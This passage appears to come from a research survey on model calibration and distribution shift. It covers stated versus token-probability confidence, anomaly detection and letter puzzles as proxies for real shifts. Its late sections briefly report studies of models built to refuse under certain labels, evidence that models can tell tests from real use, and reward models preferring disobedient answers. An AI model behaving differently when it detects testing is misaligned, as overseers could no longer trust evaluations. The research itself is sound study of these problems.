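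In an invented example, a network answers yes or no, and its confidence in "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the total score. If the input contributes 4 to the score and the biases contribute nothing, confidence is 98%. Confidence drops to 88% when the input contributes 2, to 73% when it contributes 1, and to 50% when it contributes nothing.

This only partly conflicts with the results of Ovadia and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Confidence can move toward a cautious default and still fall more slowly than accuracy, which raises ECE. The results do conflict where Ovadia and colleagues gave networks trained on handwritten digits a completely different set of images, since most of their methods still produced high confidence. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network. The parity networks described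 earlier don't fit the pattern either, since at a large distance their Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% prediction.

A designer can train a network to have a useful default for unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance p of being right satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%. Abstaining is therefore the best choice without any information about the input, and the networks abstained more often when inputs were unfamiliar.

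Kang, Wallace and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, 2024). They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions, some of which required knowledge it lacked. In one version, the correct answers to these unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C. On new questions that the models couldn't answer, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

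With open-ended trivia questions, the model's default could be a made-up answer or "I don't know". Labeling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" made the model give that reply more often as questions became less familiar. Putting the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions didn't have this effect.

These questions looked like the training questions and differed only in the knowledge they required, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a strange alphabet or cipher. A model can also give a default answer with high confidence, as the imaginary model that ignores the mutated key could when it answers "mbnq".

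### Stated confidence and token probability

Models' stated confidence also often defaults to a high level. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked three large models how confident they were in their answers about corrupted images. As the corruption got worse, the confidence estimates became less reliable, and the models were overconfident in most experiments. The models' providers didn't supply token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't check whether those were a better sign of errors.

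Ferdous made that comparison with two small open models. The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and six kinds of damage at three severities. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL, which has 2 billion parameters.

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
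| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, so users could learn almost nothing from it. Token probability usually separated right from wrong answers much better, but it failed in severe low light, where users most needed a warning. Accuracy collapsed there, but average token probability was less than 6 points lower than on clean images. The other model, SmolVLM, also failed in severe low light, and it rarely stated a usable confidence number.

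The evidence for token probability is weaker than some of the scores suggest. Ferdous reports an AUROC of 0.92 on the clean images and calls the advantage over stated confidence statistically robust, but the model made only one mistake there, so the score depends entirely on how that one answer ranked. The conditions with 7 to 13 mistakes provide better but still limited evidence.

Temperature scaling made calibration worse in severe low light. On clean images, the model was right 99% of the time but its confidence was only about 90%, so scaling raised it. Scaling also raised confidence in severe low light, where it was already far too high, and expected calibration error rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

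### Training models to state their confidence

Further training often makes models overconfident even on familiar data. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that expected calibration error (ECE) reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They saw this in two image classifiers and in a Llama model fine-tuned on science questions. Training can also target confidence directly, which raises the question of whether the improvement holds on data unlike the training data.

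Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tested this with GPT-3 and CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of computer-generated arithmetic problems. For each type of addition or subtraction problem, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that percentage as the confidence it should state. After training on about 10,000 such examples, GPT-3 stated its confidence on two other sets of problems, one involving multiplication and division and the other allowing several correct answers, as in "Name any prime number below 208?"

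GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the second set, compared with 21% on the training problems, so its confidence needed to rise to match. The calibration error in this table is similar to expected calibration error (ECE).

| Kind of confidence | Brier score, several answers | Calibration error, several answers | Brier score, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
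| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalizes reasonably well. That is fair for the problems with several answers, where stated confidence did best, although it was still too low. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was no better than that of a fixed number, and its calibration error was more than twice that of the fixed number.

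Token probability can understate a model's confidence when several answers are correct. There are 46 primes below 208, so a model that was certain to name one of them but had no preference among them would give each a probability of about 2%.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then tested them under a larger shift, on general trivia (TriviaQA), difficult science questions (GPQA) and hard factual questions (SimpleQA). Their method has a model state its confidence before and after reasoning. Its confidence beforehand should match the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed, and its confidence afterward should predict whether this particular answer is right.

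For comparison, they trained one model only to give right answers. Another, CoCA-lite, learned to state its confidence only before reasoning. These are the results for models with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Accuracy, all three | ECE, right answers only | ECE, CoCA-lite | ECE, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82–83% | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA | 57–62% | 0.418 | 0.183 | 0.111 |
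| GPQA | 58–61% | 0.400 | 0.190 | 0.025 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 0.756 | 0.399 |

All three patterns appear here. The errors in the "right answers only" column match those of a model that states 99% to 100% confidence on every question, and the errors for CoCA-lite match those of a model that always states about 80%. Always stating 80% produces a small error on mathematics, where accuracy was 83%, but a large one on SimpleQA. Even on mathematics, CoCA-lite's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.508.

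CALIBER's confidence followed accuracy much more closely but still didn't fall far enough. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was 5% and its ECE was 0.399, which suggests an average confidence of about 45%. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidence statements, ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143, so calibration depended heavily on which target was used for each statement.

### Why the probability of a string is hard to read

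Most letter puzzles have one correct answer, but that answer usually spans several tokens. Suppose a model writes "mfnq" for "lamp" with the mutated key. It gives the three ordinary letters a probability of 0.99 each but the mutated letter, f, only 0.40. The table shows three ways to combine these probabilities, both for this answer and for an eight-letter answer that also has one doubtful letter.

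| Summary | Four letters | Eight letters |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.84 | 0.92 |

One uncertain letter can decide whether an answer is an exact match, but both averages hide that uncertainty, especially in longer strings. The product of the token probabilities is the right summary for exact match because it gives the probability of the whole string, but it shrinks with every extra token. If stranger answers split into more tokens, confidence will seem to fall with accuracy even if the model is no less certain of each token.

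A model may also divide its probability between different formats of the same answer, such as "mfnq", "m f n q" and a full sentence. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so once a model has written "brid", it may give "ge" a probability near 1 even if the message wasn't "bridge".

Whole-string probabilities can also be inaccurate in themselves. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, studied this in an artificial language with known probabilities. They trained one model on web text and treated whatever it generated as the language. They then trained other models on samples of that text and compared the probabilities:

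error = log(model's probability) − log(true probability)

The models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, most severely for rare ones. The researchers then made up to 30 random changes to each of 500,000 sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. As the changes accumulated, one model went from underestimating the sentences' probability to estimating it accurately, and then to overestimating it. More training data reduced the underestimation of genuine sentences but didn't eliminate it.

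The model can overestimate a damaged string's probability and still assign it a very low one. For example, if the true probability is 10^−40, an estimate of 10^−35 is tiny but 100,000 times too high. The error matters when someone uses low probability to detect unusual text. The model tended to give damaged strings higher probabilities than equally rare genuine sentences, so a simple cutoff would flag some genuine sentences and miss some damaged strings.

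Agreement among repeated samples avoids many of these problems because it compares whole answers. But samples from one prompt may agree only because of the prompt's wording. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 trivia questions and measured how much its answers varied. AUROC was 0.79 with six samples from one wording and 0.85 with one sample from each of six wordings.

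New wordings also helped the chat version of Llama 2, raising its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 with 12 samples, but they made little difference to the version without chat training. Cox and colleagues call their measure calibration, but AUROC only measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Signs of unusual input inside a model

Suresh and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would appear before a model starts to answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal state with a few features from a large set, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They tested a small model they had trained on stories without typos. As they added typos, the number of different features in use rose almost steadily, and it was nearly 30% higher when every word contained a typo.

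They also combined two signs of unusual input into an "energy score":

reconstruction error / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The reconstruction error measures how poorly the features describe the model's internal state, and s is the median error on training text. zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it is active. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength. The score therefore rises when rare features are active or when the features describe the state poorly.

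Llama 3.1 8B also used more features as typos increased, and its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos. Misspelled words often split into more tokens, which may account for some of the extra features. Token splitting can't explain the result in the small model, because it read one letter at a time and the typos in its input didn't change the length of the text.

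A network can use more features while its total signal gets weaker, so the increase in features doesn't contradict the weaker signals that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers. The two studies also examined different kinds of network.

An unusual internal state doesn't mean the answer is wrong, since a model may handle an unusual input well. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) instead trained a small program to predict correctness from a model's internal state. The test used school mathematics problems with swapped letters and a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. At one level of swapping, the model's own confidence had a ranking score of 0.575, where 0.5 is chance, and the program scored 0.720. The program scored higher at all four levels, by 0.09 to 0.15.

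The program also worked on keyboard typos without retraining, but it barely helped on a different set of questions. The signs of failure it had learned were apparently specific to these mathematics problems.

### The missing results for string puzzles

Very few string-puzzle studies of large models report confidence at each shift level. The parity experiment did so for small recurrent networks, but the reordered-alphabet and shift-cipher experiments on large models did not. Prabhakar and colleagues tested all 25 shifts, but the probabilities in their analysis came from GPT-2 and measured how likely each answer was as a word, not how confident the tested models were. GPT-4 rated 15 questions that it had answered wrongly and called them all very easy, which suggests overconfidence. But there are no ratings of questions it answered correctly for comparison, and the ratings don't cover a series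 of shift levels.

The results from images, typos and factual questions suggest that confidence on string puzzles would fall more slowly than accuracy, but they don't show how large the gap would be. An experimenter could measure it directly with the mutated key, by comparing a model's confidence at k = 5 on "lamp", which contains a mutated letter, with its confidence on "dish", which doesn't. If confidence falls equally on both, the model is responding to the strange key as a whole. If confidence falls only on "lamp", the user can use the drop to decide which answer to check.

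## How well do the puzzles stand in for real distribution shift?

The experimenter chooses a puzzle's shift level, but nobody plans the shifts that occur when models are in use. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives the example of a diagnosis model that is trained on one hospital's data and does poorly at another with different patients or equipment. Letter puzzles can only be a proxy for such cases, which are harder to measure.

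A good proxy would predict which models hold up best under a real shift, how much accuracy they lose and what kind of mistakes they make. The puzzles may predict one of these well and another badly. For instance, tests with a mutated cipher key could show that models fall back on familiar patterns, but not which of two models will perform better on data from a new hospital.

None of the letter-puzzle experiments described so far tested whether a model's puzzle score predicts how much its performance drops under a natural shift. The closest evidence comes from image recognition, translation and questions in plain English, where researchers have compared the effects of artificial and natural changes.

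### Which models hold up best?

The largest comparison of artificial and natural shifts concerns image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The artificial shifts were existing photographs altered with noise, blur, simulated weather or tiny changes designed to cause errors. The natural shifts were unaltered photographs from other sources, such as a second test set made by repeating the original test set's procedure.

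More accurate models tend to be more accurate everywhere, so a raw score under a shift says little about robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore subtracted the score that one would expect from the model's ordinary accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy expected from the standard test

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to models without any special training for robustness. Suppose such models score 70% under the shift if they score 80% on the standard test, and 82% if they score 90%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of 5 points. A model that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −6 points, although its score under the shift is higher.

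Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the second test set, explaining about 6% of its variation. Effective robustness to the changes designed to cause errors had a correlation of −0.05 with it. For the 78 standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the second test set almost perfectly.

There were exceptions. Models trained to resist designed errors did better than expected on neighboring video frames, which differ only slightly from each other, as the altered photographs do from the originals. Brightness and blur also predicted performance on the natural shifts better than the average corruption did. But models trained on blurred or brightened photographs gained little on those shifts, so even these correlations may not reflect a shared cause.

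The classifiers are now old, but the method would suit letter puzzles. An experimenter could test many language models on the mutated key, ordinary questions and a natural shift. The puzzle would help in choosing between models only if it predicted something that the ordinary questions didn't.

The evidence from translation is mixed. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, inserted them into transcripts of talks, and compared them with artificial errors, such as swapping two letters or replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard. The table shows three programs' BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation. Higher is better.

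| Language and program | Clean text | Natural errors | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The artificial errors rank the programs in the same order as the natural errors in German, but in the reverse order in Czech. The Czech scores for natural errors are within two points of each other, so a small change could alter that ranking. Even so, charCNN looked five times as good as Nematus on keyboard typos, when the two were nearly equal on natural errors.

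Training on one kind of error didn't carry over much to the other either. When Belinkov and Bisk trained a simpler French program on keyboard typos, its score on such typos rose from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on natural errors rose only from 12.6 to 13.2. When they trained it on natural errors instead, it scored 27.5 on natural errors and 5.3 on keyboard typos.

A later experiment found more transfer. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) added only artificial noise to the training text and only natural errors to the test text. The training helped significantly when the test text contained many mistakes. The model was a transformer, a newer design, so the earlier failure may have been due to the particular model or noise rather than to artificial noise in general.

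### Do similar puzzles agree with each other?

If two puzzles of the same kind rank models differently, they can't both predict the ranking under the same real shift. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) checked whether different tests of composition, the ability to combine known parts in new ways, rank models the same way. They ranked six kinds of model, all much smaller than current chatbots, on 18 tests from four datasets. People wrote the questions in two of the datasets, and programs generated the other two from rules. One of the generated datasets, SCAN, resembles the string-function experiments. In SCAN, a model has to convert a command such as "turn left after jump twice" into the actions "jump, jump, turn left".

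Kendall's τ measures agreement between two tests as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The last column converts τ to the percentage of pairs ranked in the same order, ignoring ties; chance would give 50%.

| Tests compared | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The same test with retrained models | 0.76 | 88% |
| Two tests written by people | 0.54 | 77% |
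| Two rule-generated tests | 0.22 | 61% |
| One of each | 0.19 | 60% |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests reached a τ of 0.7. The gap between two models could vary greatly from test to test. The pretrained models T5 and BART scored 83% and 79% on new combinations in one rule-generated dataset, but 95% and 0.4% on the SCAN test that asks for new combinations with "jump".

The human-written tests may agree partly because both ask for database queries, and not only because their wording is natural. The low agreement among rule-generated tests is the more serious problem for letter puzzles, because a ranking from one puzzle may not hold even for another puzzle, let alone for a real shift.

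### How much accuracy do models lose?

Artificial errors did more damage than natural ones in every row of the table of translation results, so an experimenter relying on the artificial errors would have expected too large a loss from real mistakes. But the amounts of noise also differed. Keyboard typos affected every word, while Belinkov and Bisk had natural mistakes for only 40% of the German words and 51% of the Czech ones.

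A newer comparison, *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It tested eight models, from BERT, a small model from 2018, to GPT-5, on ordinary test questions with small changes. Some changes, such as misspelling a word, corrupted the text. Others produced fluent sentences, such as making the style casual, adding a negation or rewriting the text in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore.

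The table shows how often, in percent, a change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The figures for the first four tasks are averages over all eight models, and those for the last two are over the five large ones.

| Task | Misspelling | Casual style | Singlish | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 5.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 5.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 24.4 |
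| Finding contradictions in a dialogue | 4.5 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 30.0 |
| Judging film reviews | 2.1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| School mathematics | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Following detailed instructions | 5.8 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

The fluent changes had a larger effect than misspellings on every task. For GPT-5, misspellings altered none of the results on film reviews, while negation altered 16.7%. Testing these models only with misspellings would underestimate how much other changes in wording affect them.

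These scores count changes in both directions, so they don't measure lost accuracy. If 10 answers out of 100 go from right to wrong and 10 others go from wrong to right, the score is 20% but accuracy stays the same. Random variation can also raise the score. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran with some randomness, and a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time would, if asked the same question twice, give one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time.

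Negation also differs from misspelling because it often changes the right answer, as it did in 53% of the film reviews and 41% of the dialogues. A model that ignored the new word would get those questions wrong, much as a model that ignores the mutated key gets "lamp" wrong. Casual style and Singlish usually don't change the answer, so they are a fairer comparison with misspelling. They still had larger effects than misspelling, but they also change more of the text.

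FLUKE gives little support for using misspellings to choose between models. On the pronoun task, misspellings changed 11.2% of BERT's results and 3.1% of GPT-2's, while Singlish changed 8.3% of BERT's and 26.9% of GPT-2's. On the name-finding task, however, DeepSeek R1 had the highest score under both changes. Each change was tested on only about 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

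Model size matters more for some changes than for others. On school mathematics, misspellings altered 10% of results for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 2% for the largest, while negation altered 22% and 18%. The share for casual style also fell, from 16% to 6%, so Otmakhova and colleagues' conclusion that scale helps only with superficial changes seems too strong.

### What kind of mistakes do they make?

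Puzzles do better at predicting the kind of mistake a model will make. In the letter experiments, models sometimes followed the ordinary alphabet instead of the one printed in the puzzle, or wrote a likely word instead of the correct one. Otmakhova and colleagues describe something similar in school mathematics, where models often failed to account for a negated premise.

One of their problems describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls. A third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team, and the question asks how many students are not on the team. The answer is 24 − 7 = 17. In the altered version, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are not on the team, so the answer is 7. A model that follows the more familiar version would still answer 17.

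In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied an even smaller change, varying only the numbers in a puzzle. In their basic puzzle, named after *Alice in Wonderland*, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions with different numbers and usually ran each at least 30 times per prompt style.

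GPT-4's accuracy was close to 0% on one version and close to 100% on another. Chance can't explain that difference, because with 60 runs per version, measured accuracy would rarely fall more than about 13 points from a true accuracy of 50%. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, but their accuracy also varied widely between versions.

Nezhurina and colleagues checked whether the models had trouble with the numbers or the family relationships by describing the same family but asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models did well on these questions, and their accuracy hardly varied. The question about girls is an especially useful control because its answer, M + 1, is the same as the original puzzle's. The researchers conclude that the models failed to recognize the same structure in different versions of the puzzle.

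GPT-4's results on shift ciphers were also uneven, but how often each shift appears online provides an explanation. Nothing comparable explains why one family size in the Alice puzzle would be harder than another, so the uneven results on that puzzle don't show how performance relates to the training data.

Wrong answers often came with persuasive explanations and a confident tone. On the hardest versions, the most common answer was usually wrong, so a majority vote among repeated samples wouldn't help, and agreement among them would be falsely reassuring. The study describes the answers' tone but doesn't measure calibration, so it can't show how far confidence exceeded accuracy.

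Reasoning models that scored high on difficult mathematics didn't always do well on these simple puzzles. The table compares their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with their scores on a version of the Alice puzzle about friends instead of siblings.

| Model | MATH-500 | Alice puzzle with friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
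| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their failures may not carry over to current models. The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini varied little between puzzle versions and averaged over 70% on three newer puzzles, but they may have trained on similar puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the original puzzle and solved it almost perfectly, but its accuracy collapsed on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues produced the same pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on the original puzzle.

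The study's main limitation is its small variety of puzzles. The study shows that large swings occur in plain English, but not how common they are in the questions people really ask.

### What letter puzzles leave out

Most letter puzzles deliberately change one thing at a time, but in real use several things often change at once. The second hospital may have older patients, different scanners and another style of note-taking. A model may cope with each change alone but not with all of them together. For example, it can use the surrounding sentence to interpret a misspelled word, or a familiar word to make sense of an odd sentence, but it has less information to work with when both are unfamiliar. Studies such as *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) examine combined shifts in image models.

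The right answer may also be open to dispute. A cipher has one correct solution, but people can disagree about whether a review is positive or what counts as the name of an organization. When Otmakhova and colleagues asked people to label altered texts, agreement was 91% for pronouns after two people in a sentence swapped roles, but 59% for names after Western names and places were replaced with ones from other regions. The researchers also discarded texts that annotators found too ambiguous to label, which makes scoring more reliable but removes some of the cases that make real shifts difficult.

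A model may also recognize a new setting and act differently there, deliberately or out of habit. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model that does this. An earlier version, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

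The researchers labeled simple science questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and trained a billion-parameter model to imitate a mixture of two policies, or ways of responding. One policy answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and the other does the reverse. Each response began with the name of its policy, so the researchers could see which one the model was using.

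Next, they used reinforcement learning on the A questions only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical. Training on B had the opposite effect.

The researchers explain this with an idealized model in which training changes only the weight of each policy. If policy i has weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ on the training questions, then its score, which determines its weight, changes at the rate

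wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Suppose both policies start with a weight of 0.5, and their rewards on A questions are 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.3, so the first policy's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and the second's falls at the same rate. Eventually the model uses only the first policy, which refuses every B question. The model still knows the answers, but training has selected a policy that doesn't give them.

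The labels A and B differ by one letter, yet accuracy after training differed by 63 points. No measure based on the number of changed letters would predict this gap.

In another experiment, the researchers used years as labels, training the model on questions labeled 2025 and then on questions labeled 2026. Each round improved accuracy for the year being trained on, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who kept updating such a model with recent examples would fix its current failures but still see new ones the following year.

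Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures into their models and say that naturally occurring failures may look quite different. The experiments show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. The researchers also cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish tests from real use. A strange alphabet is an obvious sign of a test, so a model may behave differently on these puzzles than it does in real use.

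OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, studied a more realistic model and found a different limit on what carries over. It concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Researchers gave one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini extra training on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly and gave a third no such documents. All three then received the same reasoning training, and the researchers tested them in three settings.

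| Test | Which copy behaved best? |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions similar to the documents | The one with good examples, then the one with none, then the one with bad examples |
| Chat | The copies with good and bad examples did about equally well, and at least as well as the third |
| Tasks where the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

The effect was visible on tests that resembled the training documents but weakened in more realistic settings. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice questions would have overestimated it. Even among these, the effect was smaller on questions taken from a textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

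This resembles a series of levels of shift, but OpenAI didn't measure the distance between them. The settings also differ in format, difficulty and scoring, so distance may not be the only reason the effect faded. The extra documents may also have made the models better at recognizing tests. The researchers didn't control for this, so the scores don't establish how the copies would behave in real use.

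### The wind-tunnel defense

Supporters of artificial tests can reply that their simplicity makes it easier to isolate a single change. An experimenter can change a cipher's shift from 13 to 12 and leave almost everything else the same, whereas a hospital that changes its scanners can't keep its patients exactly the same. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) treats a few simple shifts, such as colors that are rare or absent in the training images, as building blocks of more complex ones. Taori and colleagues also warn against using their results to argue for abandoning artificial tests, which are precise, easy to apply and sometimes important in themselves, for instance in computer security.

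In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) asked whether models that learn from answers people can check will also judge answers that people can't. Since nobody can measure this directly, they proposed testing models on many loosely similar shifts. They compare these tests to the wind tunnels and pressure chambers that engineers use to test aircraft parts.

Researchers created 69 distribution shifts to test reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. In one extreme shift, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters was trained on Python programming and then judged about 84% of American history questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Training on ordinary Python also carried over well to a version of Python with altered rules, a change much like mutating a puzzle's key.

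Other shifts looked milder but tested for a particular mistake. One prompt asked for an animal that barks and told the responder not to use capital letters, even though using them would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the response that disobeyed. They also preferred accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones. So how strange a shift looked was a poor guide to how hard it was, and success on the extreme shifts wrongly suggested that the models had learned to judge whether a response followed instructions.

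The errors partly resembled those on ciphers. Across the shifts, the trained LLaMA model chose the right response 66% of the time, but it chose the response that was more probable as text 70% of the time. A further check cast doubt on whether the model was using probability itself. It may instead have learned to prefer helpful or agreeable responses, which are also common in its training data.

Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the shifts that tested for particular mistakes. FLUKE later found a similar contrast between misspellings and negation. In both cases, a test that only made the input look stranger would have overstated how much size helps.

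These results support the wind-tunnel comparison in one respect, because the tests revealed a mistake that ordinary questions had not. But engineers can use wind-tunnel measurements to predict the forces on a full-size aircraft because they know how those forces depend on size and airspeed. There is no comparable rule for predicting the loss of accuracy at the second hospital from the loss at k = 5.

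Clymer and colleagues found that small models' accuracy partly predicts that of larger ones. Across the 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with that of a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.95 with that of a 13-billion-parameter one. These figures support using a small model to predict a larger one on the same shifts, but they don't show whether accuracy on one kind of shift predicts accuracy on another.
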